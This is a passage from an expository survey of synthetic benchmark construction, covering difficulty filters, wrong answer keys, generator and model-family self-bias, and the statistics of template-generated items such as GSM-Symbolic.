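The CondaQA result is smaller but more convincing, because o3-mini scored 72.4% on both the sample and the full development set. The human-written questions were also longer, averaging 27 words compared with 18 for the generated ones. One passage was about a faint star near the south celestial pole. A person asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. GPT-4-Turbo asked whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, which a reader could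 answer without the passage.

Both datasets are tests, so none of these differences measures Δ. The study also used only one generator, from April 2024, and a newer model might write harder questions with the same prompts.

Other comparisons found smaller differences in the same direction. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, generated questions from the source passages of 12 existing datasets. Models scored slightly higher on these than on the human-written questions, although the generated questions were longer and more complicated. Longer questions aren't always harder. One of their examples asks for the year of a French naval deployment and repeats most of the source sentence, which gives the model more clues.

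People can find generated questions easier too. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, 24 junior doctors answered 78% of the AI-written questions correctly and 69% of the human-written ones. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also reports that the AI-written items were significantly easier. This suggests that generated questions are not easier only because models are familiar with each other's writing. But in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, the average score was 79% on 15 AI-written items and 81% on 14 written by experts. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, examinees scored slightly lower on the AI-assisted questions (64% compared with 70%), though the difference could be due to chance.

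When a test asks a system to find errors, the generator has to produce them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted model-written contradictions into research papers, and every review system it tested found these more easily than real mistakes. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, which may have given them away. By contrast, *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) found that models recognized synthetic conflicts between company documents about as often as natural ones. But it had only 27 natural conflicts and reports only that its confidence intervals are within 20 points either way, so a sizeable gap remains possible. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of detecting fake citations, has about 5 to 20 real-world fakes of each type and declines to claim that its synthetic ones are equivalent.

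### Filters that remove hard questions

Suppose, hypothetically, that a generator drafts 100 questions, of which 70 are easy for it and 30 are hard. The builder applies a self-consistency filter: the generator answers each question several times, and the question stays only if the answers agree. The filter keeps 95% of the easy drafts and 20% of the hard ones, which leaves 66.5 easy questions and 6 hard ones on average. The easy share has risen from 70% to about 92%. In general, if a share $p$ of the drafts is easy and the filter keeps fractions $k_E$ of the easy and $k_H$ of the hard drafts, then

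$$\text{easy share after filtering} = \frac{p\,k_E}{p\,k_E+(1-p)\,k_H}.$$

A system that solves 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones would score 78.5% on the unfiltered drafts and 90.4% on the filtered set, with no change in its ability. A milder filter that kept 85% of the easy drafts and 50% of the hard ones would raise the easy share only to about 80%.

*FLAMES* (2025), a study of training data, shows that real filters can behave like this. The researchers used a model to screen math problems for whether they could be solved. When they checked the screen on MATH, a benchmark of human-written problems, it rejected 30% of them, including 50% of those at the hardest of five levels. Since the MATH problems are genuine, most of these rejections were presumably mistakes. *FLAMES* also tested a strict self-consistency filter, which kept only 30% of 150,000 synthetic problems. We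 can't tell from that figure alone how many of the rejected problems were hard and how many were broken.

Benchmark builders still need the filter, because some draft questions that look hard are broken. They can test it on human-written questions of known difficulty, as *FLAMES* did, and see which ones it removes. Requiring annotators to agree can also remove good hard questions. When Gill and colleagues required two of three annotators to agree, they removed ambiguous questions but probably also some that were clear and difficult.

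### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, but 8% of the answer keys are wrong. If the system is equally accurate on questions with right and wrong keys, and never matches a wrong key, its score is 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.83, which understates its accuracy by about 7 points.

The loss is smaller, or even becomes a gain, if the system makes the same mistakes as the generator. Let $e$ be the share of wrong keys, $a$ the system's accuracy on correctly keyed questions, and $m$ the probability that its answer matches the key when the key is wrong. Then

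$$\text{reported score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m.$$

A second system might also get 90% of the correctly keyed questions right but repeat every one of the generator's mistakes, so that $m=1$. Its reported score would be about 0.91, but its true accuracy would be only 0.83 because it gets all the miskeyed questions wrong. It would score 8 points ahead of the first system when it should be 7 points behind. This is one way generator self-bias can arise.

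Self-consistency filters offer little protection against mistakes that the generator shares with related models. They remove questions on which the generator's answers vary but keep those on which it makes the same mistake every time, and a related model may well make that mistake too.

An error rate of 8% is realistic. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports a manual check of 80 generated multiple-choice questions, in which 3 had the wrong key and 3 had no correct option, or 7.5% in total. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. A model acting as judge flagged 5 questions, but only 3 were among the 6 that people had found. *X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 synthetic programming tasks made for training and found wrong reference solutions in 12.7% and wrong expected outputs in 12.7%. Nearly all of the wrong outputs came from a single fault that software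 can detect, so some key errors are easy to remove once someone looks for them.

### Making questions hard on purpose

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, start from an easy problem with a known answer and build a harder one around it. For mathematics, they take a school problem whose answer is, for example, that Jack has 4 pens. The generator adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack and asks how many Jill has, without stating Jack's number. Repeating this produces a long chain of steps. Other models check each step separately, so they never have to solve the full problem, and the finished question can be too hard for the generator to solve reliably in one go.

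The best of 15 models scored 65.4% on these mathematics problems and 63.2% on a set of questions about long documents. Simply asking for difficult questions produced easier ones, on which three leading models scored between 73% and 89%. The team also found faults in 34 of 100 mathematics problems made that way, compared with 7 of 100 made by the step-by-step method.

Wrong answer keys explain only a small part of the difficulty. If 7% of the mathematics problems are faulty, they account for at most 7 of the 35 points that the best model lost. Selection probably also contributes, because the team discarded roughly three-quarters of the mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. Scoring on the document questions is strict. An answer counts only if it includes every point in the reference and nothing irrelevant, though a real user might be happy with three points out of four.

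*DRBENCHER* (2026) generates research questions in which an agent has to identify something from clues, look up facts about it and do a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 20% right, but human reviewers judged only 76% of the questions valid. Invalid questions don't explain most of the difficulty, because even if all the model's correct answers were to valid questions, it solved only about 26% of those. The researchers also reran their difficulty filter with a different model, which kept 78.8% of the questions. They report that the answers to all 89 questions kept by both filters were identical, but this is little evidence that the answers are correct, because the filter doesn't produce them.

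The simplest way to make a test hard is to keep the questions that models get wrong. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, generated 200 multiple-choice questions and kept the 100 on which the evaluated models did worst. This method also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 16 of the 200 keys (8%) are wrong, models will miss most of those questions whatever their ability. Nearly all 16 could be among the 100 kept, which would nearly double the error rate. The method also keeps questions that the evaluated models missed by chance, which lowers their scores, so a model that wasn't used in the selection may look better by comparison.

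*MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 existing benchmarks of image understanding. Average accuracy was above 90% on nearly half of the questions, so many questions in existing benchmarks also become easy as models improve. All 12 models failed on 695 questions, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those were defective.

### Separating difficulty from ambiguity

One safeguard is to check for faults before selecting for difficulty. *pdfQA* (2026) first runs quality filters, which remove 20.4% of its synthetic questions, then drops any remaining questions that a small model can answer fully. Another safeguard is to require that a stronger model can answer the question. The instructions in *Autodata* (2026) call for questions that a weak solver gets wrong but that are clear enough for a strong one to answer.

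*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests separately whether a question has one answer and how difficult it is. Its questions concern a written set of principles for a model. To check that a question has one answer, a judge reads the principles and must choose the same option when the options appear in three different orders. To measure difficulty, a small model answers without seeing the principles. If the researchers rewrite a question to make it harder, a larger model must still be able to solve it. But such a rule excludes valid questions that the larger model cannot solve. It also works best if the larger model is unrelated to the generator, since related models may agree on the same wrong answer.

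Harder questions should also separate strong models from weak ones. Test designers call this discrimination, and they measure it by whether models that do well on the rest of the test also tend to get the question right. *BenchBench* compared six generators and found that those with a larger share of unusable questions tended to produce less discriminating tests, with a correlation of −0.62. But with only six generators, the result depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had the lowest share of unusable questions and the highest discrimination. Among the other five, the correlation is only about −0.15.

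*BenchBench* also asked the generators for questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses. Qwen3-Next's questions of this kind lowered strong models' accuracy by 62.1 points on a Chinese test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The study treats this drop as a sign of effective design, but some of it may reflect poor questions that passed the checks. Across all subjects, Qwen3-Next produced the most unusable questions of the six generators, and its questions had the lowest discrimination.

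*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that making problems longer or more complex often adds ambiguity faster than real challenge. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions use unnatural or hard-to-follow language. The MMLU questions from *YourBench* may also look harder than the originals because some are invalid, although contamination of the original MMLU could contribute to the difference.

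### Difficulty that belongs to the target use

A clear question with a correct answer key can still be hard in a way that real tasks are not. For example, few people need to work out how many pens someone has from a chain of eight statements about other people's pens. The document questions from Patel and colleagues are closer to ordinary work. In one scenario, a student looks for the procedure for refusing a rent increase. The answer is spread over several documents, which are mixed with others on similar but irrelevant matters. Accuracy fell when the team added more irrelevant documents. This difficulty is realistic for the intended use if real users search collections of that size, which a benchmark builder can check by looking at the users' files.

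Too many hard questions can distort a test's score, even if each one is valid and realistic. Suppose 5% of the requests to a shop's assistant require it to combine several policy documents, but a builder raises this to 60% to make the test challenging. If the assistant resolves 90% of ordinary requests and 50% of the complicated ones, it scores 66% on the test and 88% in real use, so Δ is −22 points. The builder can recover the 88% by labeling the two kinds of request, reporting their results separately, and weighting each result by its real frequency. This works only if the synthetic requests of each kind are as hard as the real ones, which she has to check by testing the assistant on some real requests.

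## Why a generated test favours the model that wrote it

A generated test can rank systems wrongly when the synthetic gap differs between them, and the model that wrote the test is an obvious candidate for a larger gap. This model's advantage, called generator self-bias, can arise when it writes the questions, writes the answer key, or grades the answers.

### Comparing a model's rank on its own test and on other tests

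Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 for self-bias in machine translation (*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, 2025). Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers then ranked the translations of each text by grade, with 1 as the best rank.

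Let $\theta_{i,j}$ be the average rank of model $i$ on the test made by model $j$. With $n$ models, the self-bias of model $i$ is

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_{i,j}.$$

A negative value means that the model ranks better on its own test than on its peers' tests. These are the averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo:

| Model ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test | Self-bias |
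|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude's self-bias, for example, is 1.123 minus the average of 1.564 and 1.782. Claude comes last on both of the other models' tests and first on its own, so someone choosing a translator would pick a different model with each test. Self-bias was negative and significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, at 0.005.

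### Writing the texts and grading the translations

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing the test by replacing the grader with MetricX-QE, a separate Google model that scores translations without a reference translation. They isolated the effect of grading by having each model grade translations of human-written texts.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
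| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models showed significantly more self-bias when they both wrote and graded the test than when they only wrote it. This doesn't establish that writing alone has an effect, and the paper reports no test of whether the three writing-only averages differ significantly from zero. Claude's average of −0.093 is the least convincing of the three.

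The team concludes that the bias from writing a test and the bias from grading it compound, but only Claude's results suggest this. Gemini and GPT had more self-bias when they only graded than when they did both, although the texts were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable. A builder who can change only one thing should probably change the grader first.

### Why the texts suit their writer

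A model may avoid writing texts that it can't translate well. The team first asked the models for each text together with a reference translation. When the team asked for texts alone, the translations got worse. Gemini's error score for Bemba rose from 2.73 to 8.49, but Claude's rose only from 3.89 to 4.07. Self-bias remained without the reference translations, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude on Bemba, so avoiding hard texts can't be the only cause.

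Each model's texts also resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the prompt varied the topic, length and style. On a measure of shared character sequences that runs from 0 to 100, GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against each other and about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's. A model may translate its own habitual phrases better than other models do.

In extreme cases the text repeats in a loop. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats the word "lurawinak" more than 50 times, and Gemini translated the whole passage as "carrying out various other activities". Such loops appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own loops better than its competitors do, but the evidence is weak. Gemini left loops in 90.4% of its translations of its own looping Aymara texts, while GPT and Claude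 each left them in 94.2%. With about 52 such texts, the difference is two translations. Loops also can't explain Claude's self-bias, because Claude produced none.

The team then tested whether more varied texts would reduce self-bias. From each model's 200 texts, they picked the 50 that most resembled the model's other texts, the 50 that least resembled them, and a random 50. With MetricX-QE as the grader, the most varied texts gave significantly less self-bias than the most repetitive ones for all three models. The gain was modest compared with the random set, which resembles what a builder would have without filtering. From the random set to the most varied one, self-bias went from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT and from −0.053 to 0.045 for Claude. When the generator also did the grading, filtering helped Gemini (−0.342 to −0.250) but made almost no difference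 to GPT or Claude.

### Common languages and open-ended questions

Self-bias is hard to measure when every system scores almost perfectly. In Chinese-to-English translation, each of the three models gave itself the highest grade, but the differences were tiny. Gemini gave itself an average of 6.000 and gave the other two 5.998.

The effect may also be smaller in languages that models know well. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero. The three models' English texts also had similar vocabulary diversity, whereas their texts in the less common languages differed sharply. Xu and colleagues infer that a model with a weak command of a language reuses a few patterns of its own.

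This can't explain why self-bias in grading was also larger for translation into English, because people wrote the texts in that experiment. Perhaps a model that misreads a Bemba sentence while translating it misreads it the same way while grading, and so approves its own mistake.

The team repeated the experiment with open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini's self-bias was −0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba, and Claude's was 0.005 in English and −0.180 in Bemba. GPT's was nearly the same in all three languages, at −0.205 in English, −0.208 in Korean and −0.218 in Bemba. The rule that self-bias is weaker in common languages therefore seems to hold for two of the three models.

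### Peer consensus is not ground truth

The formula treats a model's average rank on its peers' tests as its true rank, but those tests may be biased too. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, so a fair test would give each an average rank of 2. A's test ranks A at 1 and the others at 2.5, and B's test favours B in the same way. C's test is fair, but C's self-bias comes out as 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Negative values are good evidence of favouritism somewhere in the group, but they don't show how much each model contributes.

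Xu and colleagues reply that self-bias persists when MetricX-QE is the grader. This addresses the concern about biased graders, but the comparison still relies on texts that the peer models wrote. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale human evaluation would help separate self-preference from real differences in quality.

### Using a human-made test as the standard

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compare each model's performance on its own test with its performance on a human-made one. To adjust for difficulty, they divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test:

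$$R(M\mid T)=\frac{\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on } T}{\text{average accuracy of the reference models on } T}.$$

Self-bias is then

$$B(M)=R(M\mid \text{own test})-R(M\mid \text{human-made test}),$$

so here a positive value means that the model has an advantage on its own test. If it scores 80% on its own test, where the reference models average 64%, and 60% on the human-made test, where they average 50%, then $B$ = 1.25 − 1.20 = 0.05.

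Across seven generators, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a bias of 0.103 corresponds to about 6 percentage points.

Contamination may inflate some models' scores on the human-made tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, which are public. This would make $B$ too low for those models and too high for the others. Two of the seven models showed signs of contamination on MATH, and four did on MMLU-Pro. However, the study's detection method also compares scores on human-made and synthetic tests, so it can't fully separate contamination from other causes of the difference. A simple check is to compare a model's $B$ on its own test with its $B$ on other generators' tests, because contamination of the human-made test affects both equally and cancels out.

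### Mistakes in the answer key

Yuan and colleagues tested three possible sources of self-bias separately. They used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators where they needed new wording or labels.

| Source of bias | Questions | Answer key | Bias, mathematics | Bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human-written, reworded by the tested model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
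| Subject matter | Written by the tested model, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | Human-written | Tested model | 0.092 | 0.055 |

When the sources of self-bias are added together, wrong labels account for 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Each sum is larger than the total self-bias, so the sources must overlap, but a model clearly gains most from an answer key that repeats its own mistakes.

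The paper includes a short proof of why this happens. Suppose a model draws an answer to a question at random from its usual distribution, once for the key and once for the test. If it gives answer $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$, the two answers match with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. Let $E_1$ be the average of this over $T$ models, and $E_2$ the average match when every model takes every model's key, including its own. Then

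$$E_1-E_2=\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y\,[p_i(y)-p_j(y)]^2\ge 0.$$

Suppose one model answers "12" with probability 0.9 and "15" with probability 0.1, while another gives the same answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The models match their own answer keys 82% and 58% of the time, an average of 70%, but match each other's only 34% of the time. These rates don't depend on which answer is right. On average, the two models will always match their own keys at least as often as each other's, though an individual model can still do better with the other's key.

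A similar problem can arise in tests that compare answers with model-written examples. For *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026), a native speaker wrote 50 questions in Khmer, and nine models supplied 18,274 reference answers. A model's score rose when the references included its own answers, so the benchmark leaves those answers out when scoring that model.

One remedy is to settle the answer key before a model writes the test material. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, did this for most of their tasks, which use fictional patient records. They derived the diagnoses and findings from medical exam questions and standard medical vocabularies, then had Kimi 2.5 write the records. But Kimi also helped extract the diagnoses from the exam questions, so the key isn't completely independent of the model that wrote the records.

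### Combining several generators

The SILENCER method reduces self-bias by having several models write and check a test together:

1. Each generator lists the attributes that questions should vary in, such as topic, with possible values. Each then merges everyone's lists and writes questions from the result, which reduces bias in subject matter.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, which reduces bias in style.
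3. All the generators answer each question. The original author reads their answers and reasoning and then settles on a label, which makes it less likely to keep its own mistakes.
4. The method combines the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results.

The fourth step needs no human-made test. It starts by giving every test equal weight and averaging each model's relative scores across them. It then correlates each test's scores with these averages, sets any negative correlation to zero, and uses the results as the new weights. It repeats this until the weights stop changing, then samples questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

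Yuan and colleagues tried this with BenchMaker, the generation method from *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. They also measured the correlation ($r$) between the reference models' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-made test.

| Version | Mathematics: bias, $r$ | Language understanding: bias, $r$ | Common sense: bias, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generator | 0.121, 0.79 | 0.080, 0.68 | 0.110, 0.65 |
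| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100, 0.84 | 0.052, 0.71 | 0.093, 0.66 |
| Then combined equally | 0.022, 0.92 | 0.008, 0.80 | 0.018, 0.78 |
| Then weighted | 0.014, 0.94 | 0.001, 0.83 | 0.005, 0.81 |

The correlation, averaged over three tasks and two generation methods, rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in bias comes from combining the tests. If five generators each write a fifth of the questions, a generator with an advantage of 0.10 on its own questions and none on the rest has an overall advantage of about 0.02. Weighting hardly helped with three generators (0.031 to 0.030), because the method estimated their weights poorly. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

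Combining tests does less for models that wrote none of the questions. If five contributors each gain 0.02 and a sixth model gains nothing, the test is fair among the five but puts the sixth at a disadvantage. The weighting also shares a weakness with peer consensus, because if most generators make the same mistakes, their tests agree and may get more weight. The procedure also leaves most wrong labels in place. According to o3-mini, 87.7% of labels were correct before it and 89.2% after.

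### Families of models and newer models

A benchmark builder might avoid testing the generator itself but still test models from the same family, which may share its training data and tendencies. Two simple checks for a family advantage can mislead. A family may score higher on a test generated by one of its own models than on other tests because that test is easier, and it may outscore other families on that test because its models are stronger.

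*BenchBench* makes the first comparison, using computer science questions written by models from eight families. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on GPT-written questions than on the others, while Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower on their own family's questions and Claude models 9.1 points lower. The paper warns that harder questions could produce such deficits. Its difficulty figures allow only a rough correction because they exclude questions that a model graded. Qwen's questions were about 4 points harder than average for all the models tested, so adjusting for difficulty would turn Qwen's deficit into an advantage of about 1 point. Claude's were about 3 points harder, which would leave a deficit of about 6 points.

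In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 at finding relevant documents in GPT-written data, but 0.564 in data written by Claude Sonnet 4. The paper tested only one model, so the gap may just mean that Claude wrote harder data. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini models scored slightly below other families on tests written by their own family, while Claude models scored 2 points above. These differences are small and not corrected for general ability, so they don't rule out an advantage for the model that wrote the test.

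*MultivationBench* (2026) found that models from the generators' families scored 9.42 points higher overall. After accounting for ability, it found that they had no additional advantage on the model-generated tasks. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also found no significant family effect on questions designed to bring out social bias.

The broadest test on 2026 models is *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require software tools. Several model families wrote the tasks, and a program did the scoring. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest, but some models had large gaps in one direction or the other. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its family's tasks and 46.4% on the others, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.2 points higher on its family's tasks, while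 MiniMax-M3 scored 19 points lower on its own. Some of these gaps seem to be based on only a few dozen tasks, and differences in task difficulty could contribute to all of them.

Family bias also affects grading. In *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the graders. Compared with human ratings, its scores favoured GPT models on one part of the test, by about as much for other GPT models' writing as for its own. Correcting for this didn't change the order of the twelve tested models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) links family preference to familiarity. Text from a grader's own family was more predictable to it, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

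A benchmark builder can reduce the problem by leaving the questions a model family wrote out of that family's scores. When Kamiński and colleagues did this, GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third and the ranking otherwise barely changed. This works when each family wrote a small share of the questions. If one family wrote half of them, its models would be scored on a very different set of questions from other models.

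Another option is to generate the test with a model that isn't being compared. Xu and colleagues had GPT, Gemini and Claude each write and grade a Bemba test for three open-weight models, and Gemma came first, Mistral second and Qwen third on all three tests. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, but Gemma's average rank on Gemini's test (1.125) was between its average ranks on GPT's (1.110) and Claude's (1.160). The three open-weight models were far enough apart that a small bias would not have changed their order.

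## Items produced from templates

A template is a test item with slots for its details. One problem in GSM8K, the set of human-written school arithmetic problems, involves 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The number of balls is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. To turn this into a template, a builder replaces the details with variables:

> *Name* has *t* toys: *x* building blocks, *y* stuffed animals, *z* stacking rings and some bouncy balls. How many bouncy balls does *name* have?

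She also gives each variable a range and requires *t* to be larger than *x* + *y* + *z*. If a program then draws "Amira", 150, 40, 12 and 8, the new problem's answer is 90.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made 100 templates from GSM8K problems and generated 50 variants of each. Their software checked, among other things, that each problem's original values produced the original answer. The team also read ten variants of each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

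The answer key comes from a calculation, so no language model's mistakes get into it. Builders can generate new variants for every test, so a model gains nothing by memorising old answers, though it may have memorised the method. They can also change one factor at a time. In one of the Apple team's problems, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 after ten minutes. The team made harder versions by adding another price cut and then a discount on large bills. Gemma2-9B-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% when one such clause was added to each problem, and to 41.8% when two were added. But extra clauses usually require extra calculations, so the drop may reflect arithmetic slips as well as harder reasoning.

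A faulty template produces many faulty items. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) corrected the Apple templates and translated them into 14 other languages. One question asked how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on an even number twice in a row. The probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the answer could be either "twice as likely" or "25 percentage points". The team found such problems by reading every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong.

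### Variants of one template are not independent

A model that misunderstands the toy problem will probably get most of its variants wrong. Fifty variants therefore provide less information than fifty unrelated problems. With *n* items in total and *m* variants per template, the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

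Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between templates. Every variant counts as a separate item if ρ is 0, while all the variants of a template together count as one item if ρ is 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the correction to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people from the same cluster tend to resemble each other.

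With 100 templates, 50 variants of each and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196. If a model scores 80%, the margin of error is about 5.6 points, compared with 1.1 points for 5,000 independent items. More variants per template would barely help, because the effective size with 100 templates cannot exceed 100 / 0.5 = 200. Spreading the same 5,000 items over 200 templates would raise the effective size to about 385.

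These numbers are realistic. Enevoldsen and colleagues used 20 variants of each template, and their breakdown of the variance implies a ρ of about 0.4. They estimate that their 100 templates gave scores as precise as about 213 separate questions would. Going from 10 to 20 variants per template reduced the standard error by only 3%, and halving the error would take about 400 templates.

Even a low correlation between items in a cluster can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the item count. The same problem arises when researchers ask a model one question many times. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 responses to prompts repeated about 20 times each had an effective sample size of 407.

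*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating clustered standard errors directly from the scores, so evaluators don't need to know ρ in advance. Clustering is also less of a problem when two systems are compared on the same test. A hard template lowers both systems' scores, so comparing them template by template removes much of the shared variation.

### Why scores fell on GSM-Symbolic

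Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 22 of them scored lower on the variants than on the 100 original problems. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | Variants | Variants with two more clauses | Variants with an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
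| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The team's main hypothesis was that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. They also suggested that the models might have seen the original problems in training. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing only the names. This fits memorisation, because a memorised answer stays correct when only the names change. Scores would also drop more if the new numbers were harder to calculate with.

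The calculations in the toy template were probably harder than those in the original problem, which has 62 toys, because the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov measured how well two models add numbers of various lengths and used the results to predict the models' arithmetic accuracy on the template. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points across the whole test. But the predicted difference for Llama3-8B-instruct was only 0.8 points, and both estimates are based on a single template.

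Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors can explain little of the drop in scores from GSM8K to its template-generated variants. In Gemma2-9B-it's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Over the three or four calculations in a problem, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but the score fell by about 8.

Some of the drops may also be due to chance. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% on the originals comes from only 100 questions, so its true accuracy could be from about 80% to 93%. Generating more variants would not narrow that range. When Ivanova and her co-authors tested each model separately, only three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general drop when they analyzed seven models from different families together.

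Two of the four significant results look doubtful for another reason. In the Apple paper, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores on the variants, although they differ by 17 points on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8B also have identical scores on the variants. The paper may have reported one version's results for both versions of each model.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understood a problem would solve it every time, whatever names appear in it. That may be a fair definition of understanding, but it doesn't make a score on 100 questions more precise.

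Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original open models with a method that accounts for shared templates. The change was significant for eight of them, compared with about one expected by chance. Gemma-7B, which had the largest drop in the Apple paper, was not among the eight. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

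The causes seem to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculations, which suggests weak arithmetic. Number size didn't explain the drops for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, and Długosz and colleagues attribute them to patterns learned in training. So the drop was probably real for some 2024 models, but it is poor evidence that language models in general could not reason.

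Newer open models score slightly lower on variants than on the original items. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested models including Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, and found that accuracy averaged 3.1 points lower on variants across all languages. In English the difference was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0. If the models had memorised the English wording of the originals, English should have had the largest drop, but it had the smallest. This doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model might recall an answer even when it reads the question in another language.

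### Irrelevant details

The largest drops in accuracy in the Apple study came from adding an irrelevant detail to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new details for the variants, of which 945 were usable. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the details to be truly irrelevant. One rejected detail was that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total.

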